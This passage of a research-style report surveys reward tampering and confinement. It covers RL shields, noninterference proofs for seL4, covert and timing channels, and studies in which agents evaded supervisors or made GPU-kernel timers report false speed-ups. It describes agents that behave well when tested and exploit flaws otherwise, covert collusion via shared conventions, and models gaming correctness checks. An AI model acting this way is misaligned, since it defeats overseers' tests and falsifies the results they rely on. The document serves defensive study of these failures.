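Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach, but think it is unavoidable when the safety of an action depends on the state of the environment. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues write that designers seldom know the environment's dynamics as well as shields normally require. Their method tries each action in each state many times in a simulator, estimates a range of plausible probabilities for each outcome, and builds a shield against the worst case in those ranges. In their experiments, the method guarantees with 95 per cent confidence that the probability of a violation stays below a chosen limit.

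They tested it on three simulated tasks, including a version of Pacman, using 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each state. Their shields stayed within the limit, but shields built from single best estimates often exceeded it when data were scarce.

More data can't fix the problem of missing effects, however. The paper notes that without further assumptions, sampling can never prove that an outcome is impossible. Suppose an action has a side effect once in 100,000 tries. After 20,000 tries, there is still an 82 per cent chance that the side effect has never appeared. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues get round this by assuming either that they know which outcomes are possible or that every possible outcome has some minimum probability. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues use a shield that improves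 while the agent trains, but they also take the set of possible outcomes as given. These assumptions are reasonable for a small simulated world, but with tampering, the possible outcomes are themselves in dispute.

### Four replies, fifty turns

Even a perfect judgement about each single action may not be enough, because harmless actions can combine into a harmful sequence. Return to the customer-service agent with its four approved replies, and let a conversation last 50 turns. The number of possible sequences of replies is

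4^50 = 2^100 ≈ 1.27 × 10^30

A filter that judges replies one at a time and approves all four lets through every one of these sequences. There are too many to inspect, since a computer checking a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years. A list of the harmful ones would also be too long to write out, with more than 10^21 entries even if only one sequence in a billion were harmful.

Counting the sequences can't show whether any of them is harmful, but the Super Mario exploit shows that a sequence can be harmful even when each button press in it is permitted. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives a small mathematical example. The specification allows at most a 10 per cent chance of reaching a bad state. A common type of shield permits each of two successive actions, but an agent that takes both exceeds the limit.

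There are too many sequences to list, but a simple rule can still ban most of them. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes a monitor that forbids a program to send any message after it has read a file. The monitor has just two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". If two of our agent's four options were reading a file and sending a message, this monitor would ban all but about one in 100,000 of the 2^100 sequences without listing any of them. A shield can do the same, because it too can keep track of what has happened so far.

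The difficulty is to find a rule that describes what the harmful sequences have in common. Schneider proves that a monitor that watches a single run of a program, and stops it when necessary, can enforce only policies whose violations show up at a definite point in that run. Such a monitor cannot exactly enforce a policy on information flow, because whether information passed from x to y depends partly on what y would have been in other runs, which the monitor does not observe.

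Tampering through a person's opinions seems to have this structure. Everitt and colleagues' test for such influence depends on what the user would have clicked on if their opinions had been different, which no transcript records. A monitor can still enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on any praise for the rater, but this will also block harmless conversations. Schneider points out that the strictest policy forbids every run.

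### How learners respond to being restricted

Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to train an agent when a shield replaces its unsafe action with a safe one. Training can either penalize the agent for the action it chose or give it the reward that the safe action earned. Under either scheme, the trained agent may still choose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

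Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study the question more generally. They add one element to the standard decision process, a function

P_A(a | π, s)

which gives the probability that the agent actually carries out action a in state s when its policy is π. With no interference, this is just the policy's own probability. With a filter, it is zero for blocked actions. Because the function can depend on the whole policy, it can also describe a supervisor who tests the agent elsewhere before letting it act.

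An agent might try to get around such a restriction by steering towards situations where the restriction is weaker, for instance by disabling an off switch. It can also shape its policy so that the restriction doesn't apply, for instance by looking harmless to an inspector. Whether training encourages either behaviour depends on the algorithm.

Q-learning keeps a table of values Q(s, a), each an estimate of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step, it moves the entry for the action the agent really took towards

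R + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

where R is the reward just received and s′ is the new state. The maximum covers every action, including any that a supervisor would override. Langlois and Everitt prove that the table therefore settles on the values it would have if there were no restriction at all, provided the agent carries out every action in every state infinitely often.

Sarsa, another standard algorithm, uses the value of the next action where Q-learning uses the maximum. That action can be the one the policy would choose (Virtual Sarsa) or the one the agent takes after any interference (Empirical Sarsa). With Virtual Sarsa, the agent learns to ignore restrictions, as in Q-learning. With Empirical Sarsa, if the algorithm converges, the agent learns to allow for future restrictions but not for one on its current action. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and favour those that earn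 the most reward, produce agents that take every restriction into account.

The paper tests this in a small environment with a supervisor. The agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality, and 10 per cent of the time it gets the one it didn't choose. In simulation, completing the task earns 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1. In reality, they earn 2 and 3. Before the agent acts in reality, the supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives −3. Each algorithm learned the same behaviour in all 100 of its training runs. The average rewards in the last column follow from the rules of the environment.

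| Algorithm | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |
| Honest policy, for comparison | Reality | Completes the task | Completes the task | 1.8 |

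The evolution strategy produced an agent that behaves well in the test and exploits the flaw outside it. The agent learned this without any explicit reference to deception in its training, because policies of this kind received more reward.

The Q-learning agent kept attempting the exploit and being stopped by the supervisor because the algorithm attributes the −3 to the abort, which is the action the agent actually took, and leaves the high value of exploiting unchanged. Langlois and Everitt consider this arguably the better outcome, since the supervisor can learn from the failed attempts that the reward is faulty. But the agent ignored the restriction while still having an incentive to tamper, and it would have succeeded without a supervisor.

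An agent that ignores interference with its actions may also fail to avoid harmful interference. In two further environments, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left an off switch alone but drank a bottle of whisky that made their later moves partly random. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

Developers may not be able to rely much on Q-learning's indifference. The proof is about tables of values, and its condition fails for any action that a filter always blocks, because the agent never carries it out. Language model training also looks more like the evolution strategy than like Q-learning. Du and colleagues' trainer scores whole attempts, so it will reinforce one that gets past a restriction and earns a high reward. Langlois and Everitt mention an earlier case, reported by Saunders and colleagues, in which an agent learned to produce inputs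 that defeated a learned action filter.

### What restriction buys and what it costs

Restrictions are still useful. Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on two grid worlds, a simulated car, an Atari submarine game and the water tank. Shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded agents and usually learned faster. A car with a shield never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In tasks like these, designers can write down everything that matters, and if the specification covers every route to tampering, the shield removes every opportunity for it.

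Some work by language-model agents is narrow enough for this approach too. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote formal rules for simulated retail and airline agents, such as requiring the agent to identify a customer before opening an order. Their system checks each tool call against all the agent's earlier actions. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, compliance with the rules rose from 77.4 to 100 per cent, and the share of tasks completed within the rules rose from 71.8 to 75.2 per cent. These company rules have no connection to reward, but similar ones could protect test files.

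A restriction that can't close every route can still close most of them. Removing one of the customer-service agent's four replies cuts the number of possible 50-turn sequences by a factor of nearly 1.8 million, though 7 × 10^23 remain. A restriction can also slow an agent down. Choosing one reply out of four conveys two bits of information, so an agent that had to pass 1,000 bits to an accomplice through its replies would need 500 turns, during which somebody might notice.

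Guaranteeing safety by restricting actions makes an agent less useful. A classical shield blocks any action that could lead to a bad state with probability above zero. Heck and colleagues warn that this may mean blocking most actions, and they prove that shields which tolerate some risk face an unavoidable trade-off. Suppose a coin toss sends an agent into one of two rooms. Each room has a safe action and a disastrous one, and the specification allows a 50 per cent chance of disaster. An agent that would take the disastrous action in only one room is within the limit, while an agent that would take it in both is certain to end in disaster. The shield's decision can depend on which room the agent is in, but not on what the agent would have done in the other. A shield that permits the disastrous action in both rooms therefore fails to stop the second agent, while one that blocks it in either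 room interferes with an agent that was keeping to the limit.

Restrictions can also hinder learning. Brorholt and colleagues note that an overcautious shield may stop the agent from exploring, which prevents it from collecting the data needed to loosen the shield. Language-model agents have a similar problem when a filter only blocks requests. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often kept repeating blocked requests. Its own shield also suggests a permitted next step. On a set of airline tasks, the share that GPT-5.4 mini got right in all five attempts rose from 34 to 61 per cent. A language model translates the company's manual into formal rules for the shield, with no guarantee that the translation captures every requirement.

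Anand and colleagues say that their shield acts only on requests to use tools and can't ensure that what the agent writes is correct, so it isn't suitable for work that involves talking to people. An agent whose reward comes from human raters does most of its work in writing. Designers could make that writing checkable by limiting the agent to the four approved replies and ending each conversation after ten turns. A computer with a test for harm could then check all 4^10 (about a million) possible sequences, but the agent would be of little help to most customers with complicated problems.

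## Theory: what computer security has proved about sealing a program

Limiting an agent to four approved replies is an extreme way of controlling what it can affect. Operating-system researchers have worked for half a century on the more general problem of letting an untrusted program do useful work on a shared computer while controlling what gets out of it. They have produced exact definitions and some very large machine-checked proofs. Most of this work is about protecting secrets, so it needs some adapting before it applies to reward.

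### The customer and the bill

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives confidential data to a program, called the service, that belongs to somebody else. For example, a tax program has to read the customer's income to calculate the tax, but its owner must not learn that income. The confinement problem is how to prevent the service from passing the data to anyone except the customer.

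The owner expects payment, so a bill has to go out. If the service writes the bill, the amount can carry information about the customer. A bill for any whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,000 can convey almost 10 bits, enough to tell the owner which of a thousand income brackets the customer is in. Lampson thought that restricting the form of bills could reduce this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but that eliminating it would take more far-reaching measures.

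Lampson sorted the possible leaks into storage that the service can write and an outsider can read, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels. Covert channels are those that nobody intended to carry information, such as the service's effect on how busy the computer is.

Total isolation, in which the service calls no other program, would stop all of these. Lampson called that rule quite impractical, because even ordinary requests to the operating system can leak information. He proposed "masking" instead, in which the customer determines everything the service puts into its legitimate and covert channels. Customers would write their own bills, much as companies do with purchase orders. The vendor publishes its prices, the customer works out the amount, and the service can refuse the job. For the covert channels, the operating system would have to make the program's visible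 effects match the customer's specification, perhaps by slowing it down. This could be inefficient, so a customer who can tolerate some leakage might prefer to limit the capacity of the covert channels.

Lampson argued that a trustworthy operating system was possible because the number of channels, though surprisingly large, was finite, and designers could block them one by one. But he doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system, and his own examples were only the ones he had thought of.

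### Noninterference

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer published a definition in 1982 that doesn't depend on a list of channels. According to *Noninterference*, Purdue University's lecture notes on their paper, they separated the model, which describes what a system does, from the security policy, which states what it must do. Verification means proving that the model satisfies the policy.

The idea is simple. Alice does not interfere with Bob if nothing she does changes anything he sees. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, puts this in symbols. A system starts in state s₀ and carries out a sequence of actions α. Each action a belongs to a domain, dom(a), which is the user or program that performs it, and the policy states which domains may influence which. The function purge(α, v) deletes from α every action by a domain that may not influence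 v. The system is secure if, for every α and every a,

output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, purge(α, dom(a))), a)

Here run(s₀, α) is the state the system reaches after α, and output(s, a) is the result of performing a in state s.

Suppose the policy forbids Alice from influencing Bob. Alice saves a file, Bob prints a page, and then Bob asks how much disk space is free. Purging removes Alice's action and leaves Bob's actions in place. If Bob sees less free space with Alice's action than without it, the system isn't secure, even though he can't open her file. Schneider's monitors can't enforce this kind of security exactly, because checking it requires comparing different runs, but engineers can prove in advance that a system has it.

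Under Rushby's version of Goguen and Meseguer's "unwinding theorem", a system is secure for action sequences of any length if three conditions hold for single steps. First, two states that look the same to a domain must give it the same outputs. Second, taking the same action in both states must lead to states that still look the same to that domain. Third, if one domain may not influence another, its actions must leave the other's view of the system unchanged.

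The unwinding conditions require the forbidden influence to be zero at every step, which guarantees that it stays zero over any number of steps. A filter that checks the customer-service agent's replies one at a time is much less strict and can't guarantee this.

### Bits per second

When zero leakage costs too much, designers can measure how much gets through. The capacity of a channel is the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably, using the best possible code. Claude Shannon's formula for one use of a channel is

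C = max I(X; Y)

where X is what the sender puts in, Y is what the receiver gets, and I(X; Y) is the average number of bits that Y reveals about X. The maximum is over all the ways the sender could choose X.

A channel that delivers every bit correctly has a capacity of 1 bit per use. If noise flips one bit in ten at random, the capacity falls to 0.53. If noise flips 49 in every 100, the capacity is about 0.0003, so conveying one bit reliably takes roughly 3,500 uses. Noise alone therefore doesn't close a channel. Lampson made the same observation about a program's effect on system performance, noting that any nonzero effect can convey information with suitable coding.

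A slow channel can also leak a lot if nobody closes it. At one bit per second, it leaks 60 × 60 × 24 = 86,400 bits a day, which is about 10,800 characters or 1,800 words of English. A 256-bit encryption key would leak in just over four minutes.

The US government's Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria once set official thresholds for such leaks. The criteria appeared in August 1983 and became a Defense Department standard in December 1985, according to the National Computer Security Center's *The Rainbow Books*. They classed a covert channel of more than 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed and a system that leaks as fast as it normally prints can hardly be called secure. They classed channels below one bit per second as acceptable in most applications, given the likely cost of slowing them further, although a machine that met this threshold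 could still leak a short document every day.

### A kernel with a proof

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls which programs can use which memory. In 2013 Murray, Matichuk and colleagues reported in *seL4* what they believed was the first complete machine-checked proof that a general-purpose kernel controls the flow of information. The proof covers the 8,830 lines of C code that make up the seL4 kernel, whereas earlier proofs of this kind covered hand-written models of the code.

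The property they proved is a variant of noninterference. The kernel divides the computer into partitions, each holding a group of programs. If two states of the computer look identical to one partition, to the scheduler, and to every partition allowed to send it information, then they must still look identical to that partition after any number of steps, whatever the other partitions contain.

The proof assumes that, once the system has started up, all software outside the kernel is malicious and works together, and that the attacker knows all the code and can run any instructions. The theorem covers every program, including those that only a superhuman intelligence could write, so Everitt and colleagues' forecast that a capable agent may find ways around most defences does not apply to it.

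It does so only if its assumptions hold. Murray and colleagues assume that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 450 lines of assembly code are correct. They also assume a single processor in a physically secure place, a suitable configuration, and devices that can't access memory directly. They note that attackers have broken many systems with published security proofs, because the proof contained a mistake, an assumption was unrealistic, or the proven property was weaker than people had thought. Machine checking largely prevents mistakes in the proof, but not the other two problems.

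Work on the proof also uncovered leaks that nobody had listed. Some of them, including one that involved deleting objects shared between partitions, surprised people who had worked with seL4 for years. The team ruled that one out by restricting how users may configure the system, and then had to prove that the restriction was sufficient. Attempting a proof helps with Lampson's problem of channels that nobody has thought of, because some step will fail if such a channel exists within the model. The proof may still succeed if the channel is in a part of the hardware that the model omits.

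This work took about 51 person-months, on top of some 25 person-years for an earlier proof that the kernel works as specified. Repeating that effort for all the software in a training system would be hopeless, but it may not be necessary. A seL4 partition can contain an entire Linux system with its applications, so engineers could put a coding agent's whole environment in one partition and its verifier in another without proving anything about Linux.

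### Timing

The 2013 proof does not cover timing channels, which leak information through how long operations take. Processors keep traces of recent work to speed up later work, so one program's speed can depend on what another program did before it. Murray and colleagues thought that nobody could fully prevent such leaks on ordinary hardware and that the best available option was to slow them.

Ge and Chothia (2018) argued in *Time Protection* that operating systems should protect timing just as they protect memory, and presented a version of seL4 that did so. The principle is that programs must not share any hardware whose state can affect their speed. The operating system either divides this hardware between programs or resets it before the next one runs, and it makes every switch between programs take the same amount of time.

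Sison (2026) reports in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that the method worked where the hardware supported it, but that all the x86 and Arm processors tested lacked some of the necessary functions, so some channels could not be closed. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind this work, states on its *Time Protection* project page that complete protection isn't possible on present hardware. With colleagues at ETH Zurich, the group now has an experimental processor with the missing functions.

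*Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) proves that no information leaks through the timing effects of a processor's internal state if every address a program might touch lies within its own share of memory and the hardware meets stated requirements. The proof considers every address the program might touch because nobody can predict the exact order in which a modern processor accesses memory. It covers a processor with one core and excludes physical channels such as temperature and power consumption.

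Connecting this result to the actual kernel has been slow. *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026), a talk from September 2026, reported that the proof was still in progress. The original approach had left more than 685 breakages in existing seL4 proofs, and the group had switched to another. The group is starting with total isolation, where partitions don't communicate, and plans to address one-way communication later, which is harder because reading a message can affect the sender's timing. The group has found a way to copy messages that removes this effect, with an overhead of roughly 19 to 34 per cent.

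### When one bit is enough

All these results limit how much information can escape. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (June 2026), Schroeder de Witt asks how useful such a limit is when the service and its owner are both learned agents that can reason about each other. In his version of Lampson's story, the customer can't rewrite the service or inspect its billing code, and can only check that a bill looks plausible, so masking is no longer an option. Leakage is still at most the capacity of each bill multiplied by the number of bills, however clever the service is, but this limit may reveal little about how much harm the service can do.

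Suppose the customer's record contains 10,000 bits and only one bit can leak. A faulty program might leak an arbitrary bit, such as part of a postcode, which is almost useless. A strategic service could instead work out whether the customer is likely to default on a loan and use the bit to send the answer.

This works only if the owner knows which question the bit answers. Schroeder de Witt argues that the service and its owner can settle on the question through shared knowledge, without communicating. Two people who lose each other in an unfamiliar city may both go to the main railway station, because each expects the other to think of it. Economists call such an obvious choice a Schelling point. Similarly, the service and its owner may each work out which fact would do the most damage, so the bill needs to carry only the answer.

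By his account, an argument that moves from a small leak to a small harm has to establish at least one of three things:

1. The sender is not strategic, so it has no tendency to pick the most damaging fact.
2. The sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge to settle on the same damaging fact.
3. The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them, meaning the average number of bits needed to convey it.

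The capacity condition is easy to meet when the harm is spread over a long record, such as a complete medical file. It is much harder to meet for a single yes-or-no fact, and as stated it is also too weak to protect one. A fact with even odds has an entropy of one bit, so a channel with a total capacity of half a bit satisfies the condition, yet it can let the owner guess the fact correctly 89 per cent of the time. Schroeder de Witt recognises elsewhere in the note that the channel would have to carry almost no information about the fact.

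He thinks developers of learned agents will rarely be able to rely on any of these conditions. No one can fully specify how such an agent behaves, and he cites evidence, some of it preliminary, that language models can settle on the same conventions without communicating. He also expects capable agents to build channels that a monitor can't detect. He concludes that when developers can't limit the agents' reasoning or shared knowledge, the customer is safe only if the agents have goals that keep them from doing harm. He therefore recommends prioritizing work on incentives and on what becomes common knowledge between agents over better monitoring and further cuts in capacity.

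One example is enough to establish that leakage and harm can differ. The distinction is not entirely new, as Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that researchers in quantitative information flow already measure leaks by their value to an attacker. His claim that nobody can remove every hidden channel in practice is a judgement about capable agents, and no theorem proves it for a well-isolated partition. He turns to incentives, but he also writes that it is hard to specify learning goals that reliably prevent harmful behaviour.

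### From secrets to scores

Confidentiality means that secrets don't reach people who shouldn't have them, and integrity means that nobody changes anything without permission. Reward tampering is mainly an integrity problem.

Lampson mentioned this kind of problem but set it aside. He wrote that a service may not only leak data but also "not perform as advertised", and he saw no general technical solution to the latter except certifying the program. He was somewhat reassured that the customer would at least have the faulty output as evidence. This is less reassuring in training, because the trainer reads only the score, and a 1 obtained by tampering looks like any other 1. Someone would have to examine the agent's work to tell the difference.

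An earlier proof about seL4 concerns integrity. As Murray and colleagues summarise it, a program can change only what its access rights allow, and in suitable configurations no program's rights ever grow. If the proof's assumptions hold, a coding agent whose partition has no right to write to the verifier's code or stored tests can't alter them. That would rule out most reward-function tampering by such an agent, a far stronger guarantee than a list of forbidden commands.

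It would be tempting to go further and require full noninterference between agent and grader. The definition fits, with the agent as the domain that may not influence and the grader as the domain that observes. But let α be everything the agent does in a session. Purging deletes all of it, so the definition requires

output(run(s₀, α), grade) = output(run(s₀, nothing), grade)

Under full noninterference, the agent would get the same grade whatever it did, so it would have nothing to learn from. The task therefore rules out full noninterference, however good the hardware and the proofs are. A timing proof for total isolation also won't cover a graded agent, because the agent needs at least one-way communication with its grader.

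Rushby's report deals with policies that allow influence only through a named intermediary. In his example, an encryption controller, messages arrive on one side and leave on the other, and everything that crosses must go through either the encryption unit or a bypass for the address information. A similar policy for a coding agent would let it influence the verifier only through a submission folder. Proving that a system enforces this policy would exclude every other route in the model, including those nobody had thought of.

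It would not show that the submissions are harmless. Rushby notes in a footnote that specifying what the intermediaries must do is a separate problem. In a chess program, the intermediary is a short piece of code that accepts only legal moves, which solves the problem. A verifier that runs the agent's code has no such simple check, because the submission is a program. When a person reads the agent's answer, the intermediary passes on text, and no kernel has a definition of misleading text. Proposals to seal the rater in with the agent don't change this, because the rater still has to read what the agent writes.

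Lampson's other remedies don't help with the submission either. With masking, the designers would determine what the agent submits, which would leave nothing to grade. They could still mask incidental routes, for instance by reporting every result after the same delay.

Limiting capacity fails for a similar reason. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit per attempt, and an honest agent needs to influence the same bit to earn a pass for good work as a tampering agent does to cheat. If designers limit that influence so tightly that the agent can't tamper, it can't learn either. This is the yes-or-no case in which Schroeder de Witt finds capacity limits least useful. His argument about shared knowledge, however, requires two strategic parties, and a verifier that only runs tests isn't strategic. The argument may apply when a language model does the grading, especially if the agent and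 grader are versions of the same model and so share many conventions.

Confidentiality still matters to reward, because an agent that can read the hidden tests can pass them without doing the task. Side channels can leak such information, and some turned up in a laboratory's training systems in 2026. Even with perfect isolation, the reward reveals up to one bit about the tests per attempt. Timing can also affect integrity, because a verifier that cuts off slow programs or rewards fast ones uses time as an input, and the 2013 proof barely covers time.

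### What computability rules out

Some writers have looked for a broader impossibility result in the theory of computation. The best-known attempt is *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021), which starts from Alan Turing's theorem that no procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop.

No procedure can decide, for every program, whether running it would harm people. For any harmless program T and any input x, we can write a new program that runs T on x and then, if T stops, does something harmful. The new program causes harm exactly when T stops, so a procedure that could decide whether every program is harmful could also decide whether T stops on x, which Turing proved impossible in general.

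The proof is valid, but it concerns predicting what a program will do, whereas a sandbox limits what the program can do. By the same reasoning, no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever print the letter q. A filter that deletes every q from the output still guarantees that none gets out. The seL4 proof likewise covers arbitrary programs without predicting what any of them will do.

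The theorem rules out only a procedure that gives the right answer about every program. Engineers can still use one that approves only programs it can prove safe, though, like an overcautious shield, it will reject many harmless ones.

Real training runs are also finite, and whether a program stops within a given number of steps is decidable, because one can run it for that many steps and see. Checking every possible behaviour may still take impractically long, as with the 2^100 conversations, but this is due to the size of the calculation, not Turing's theorem.

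The argument doesn't depend on superintelligence either. It applies to any general-purpose programming language, so if it showed that containment is impossible, it would show this for even the simplest untrusted program. It also assumes that "harm" is already defined. For a grader that reads an agent's explanations, the hard part is defining which influences on the grader are improper, and even a procedure that could solve the halting problem would need that definition.

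## Experiments in which the scoring apparatus was within reach

Engineers can test whether a particular grader has a gap that an optimiser would find by running an optimiser against the real grader and examining how it got its score. No theorem can settle this question for them. Researchers have run such tests with electronic circuits, programs scored on their speed, and language models. This section starts with the circuits because the optimiser that produced them was too simple to be suspected of planning.

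### Circuits that used more than their wiring

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, let a genetic algorithm design a circuit on a real chip instead of in a simulation. A genetic algorithm scores a population of candidate designs, then makes the next generation by copying, combining and randomly altering the better ones. Here each design was a string of 1,800 bits that set the connections and functions of 100 cells in one corner of the chip. Each cell was meant to work as a simple logic gate.

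The circuit had to tell a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000, putting out 5 volts for one and 0 for the other. Timing made this difficult, and many people thought it couldn't be done. A cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat, and the circuit had no clock or other outside parts for measuring longer intervals.

To score a design, the equipment loaded it onto the chip and played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. It added up the output voltage over each burst to get a reading, and then calculated

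fitness = 1/10 × |k₁ × (sum of the 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the 10 kHz readings)|

The two constants prevent a small form of gaming. When both were 1, slight frequency effects in the measurement gave some credit to designs that just copied the input to the output, and the search could never move past them. Thompson chose constants that differ by less than 1 per cent so that copying earned nothing.

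After two to three weeks and 5,000 generations, the best circuit switched cleanly between 5 volts and 0. To find out how it worked, Thompson first traced every wired path that led to the output and discarded the rest, about half of the cells and wires. He then froze cells at constant values, one by one, to see which the circuit needed. It needed 32 cells, some of which had no wired path to the output. Freezing one of these severely damaged performance, although its own output was not connected to anything. He suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

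Tracing wires uses the same reasoning as reading a causal influence diagram, where one variable can't influence another unless a path leads from the first to the second. The reasoning was valid, but the wiring diagram left out some of the ways the cells affected each other.

A circuit that depends on such effects may not work elsewhere. Thompson doubted that this one would run on another chip of the same type, but in the test he reports, he moved the designs to another region of the same chip. The best design lost about 7 per cent of its fitness there. Another design from the final population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

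This circuit worked as intended, and the grader measured it correctly. In later experiments, some circuits scored well without doing the intended task. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Layzell's attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. The circuits were built from ten transistors, and the target was 25,000 cycles per second. Engineers normally use a capacitor to set the rate, but Layzell deliberately left capacitors out. The score rewarded a steady frequency close to the target. It also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was only noise, because random starting circuits almost never oscillate and the search needed something to build on.

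Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 per cent of the target. Some other circuits scored highly but did not oscillate stably when the researchers examined them. They were using tracks on the printed circuit board as an aerial and amplifying radio signals from nearby PCs. Each evaluation lasted about 2 milliseconds, and the signals were stable enough over that time to earn a good score.

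Layzell's scoring rule gave no credit for frequencies of 60 cycles per second or less, so that the 50-cycle hum of the British mains would not count as oscillation. He had not anticipated the radio signals, and the rule did not exclude them.

By Everitt and colleagues' standard, the evolved radio is closer to input tampering, like holding a picture in front of a camera, than to gaming. The experimenters assumed that the signal they measured came from the circuit, and the radio broke that assumption. One could still call it gaming, because the frequency meter worked as built.

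Layzell's earlier circuits used the oscilloscope that measured them as a connection to ground, and stopped working when he unplugged it. Some of the later oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, despite good power supplies and extensive filtering of the mains. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected in the oscillators failed to oscillate, which suggests that the real circuits were also using something else.

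A genetic algorithm copies strings of bits that scored well. It has no representation of a PC or an oscilloscope, so these results are evidence of unintentional physical influence that the designers had not modelled. Thompson's first attempts failed because the grader registered only whether the voltage was above or below a threshold, so small improvements earned no credit. This kind of blind search is therefore unlikely to find a route to reward that scores nothing until it is complete, but an agent that can reason about its grader doesn't have this limitation.

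Bird and Layzell argue that it would be practically impossible to get the same kind of result in a simulation, because the experimenter decides in advance which interactions exist. A simulated circuit can't pick up radio waves, for example, if the simulator doesn't include them. Bird and Layzell regard this as a weakness of simulations for studying how new senses evolve, but it helps anyone trying to protect a grader, and it is why the chess program is so hard to fault.

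### Programs that share a computer with their stopwatch

Much of the recent evidence comes from programs for graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models. These small programs are called kernels, but are unrelated to operating system kernels. Faster ones save a great deal of money, so developers have used language models to write them. In KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, a model receives working code and has to write a faster version. The grader runs the new version, checks its answers against the original's, and measures how long it takes.

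When an agent is scored on how fast its code runs, the code and the timer may run on the same machine, and even in the same process. The score also has no fixed maximum. A program that appears to run 100 times faster scores higher than one that appears to run twice as fast, whereas a coding agent scored on tests has nothing more to gain once they all pass.

In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that combined language models with evolutionary search. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that outside analysts could not verify the claimed speed-ups. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a reader who examined some of the programs noticed that this was because the system had found a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which in a number of cases let its programs avoid the correctness check.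 Sakana confirmed this and apologised. A copy of its statement on the web page *AI CUDA Engineer* adds that the company had since made its evaluation code more robust, to eliminate "many of such loopholes".

Avoiding the correctness check is tampering because the grader no longer worked as designed. Sakana discovered the avoidance only after publishing the results, so it was evidently not obvious from the scores.

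Models also exploit flaws in scoring when the score is used for training. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a system that uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write faster GPU code. In its first version, 82 of 250 generated programs (32.8 per cent) exploited a loophole in the timing. The timer did not record part of their work, so the overall speed-up appeared to be 18-fold. The programs still passed the correctness check because the work was complete by the time the grader compared the answers.

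*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) breaks down by type the 589 submissions from AI agents that its checks flagged and rejected, 14.5 per cent of the total. The last column in this table applies the distinction between gaming and tampering, which the benchmark does not use.

| What the program did | Submissions | Share of all submissions | Gaming or tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated less precisely than the task required | 259 | 6.4% | Gaming |
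| Made the timer report false times | 134 | 3.3% | Tampering |
| Kept work out of the timer's view | 100 | 2.5% | Arguable |
| Reused answers saved from an earlier check | 67 | 1.6% | Gaming |

More than half of the rejected submissions in the table left the scoring apparatus alone and exploited what it failed to check, but nearly a quarter of all rejected submissions made the timer report false times. Whether the third row counts as tampering is arguable for the same reason as with the evolved radio. The timer accurately reported the work it could detect, but the program broke the assumption that it could detect all the work.

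Other work on GPU code has found mostly gaming. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six types of hack that appeared during training. In one, the model called the existing routine it was supposed to replace. In another, it also passed the routine's answer through a new program that changed nothing. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* reports similar patterns, including programs that computed nothing and passed because of how the grader reused memory.

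### How far repairs have gone

Benchmark designers have since repaired many of these flaws. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) compared each program with a faster baseline and added hidden tests. Five models wrote 453 programs that still appeared to beat the baseline, and two language models independently inspected them. The audit confirmed six hacks, or 1.3 per cent of those programs.

The audit's rate of about one hack in 75 programs is far below the rates in *CUDA-L1* and *SOL-ExecBench*, but the three figures come from different models and problems, so the gap doesn't measure how much the repairs achieved. The audit's count also leaves out any hack that both judges missed. Even so, such a low rate when programs were rewarded for measured speed suggests that ordinary care helps a great deal.

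*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* uses a language model as a judge during training, alongside an automatic analysis of whether the program's new code can ever run. Once a judge's verdict affects the reward, the judge is another part of the reward process that needs protection, because a program can earn reward by misleading it. The automatic analysis is harder to mislead, but its scope is much narrower, since it checks only whether code can run.

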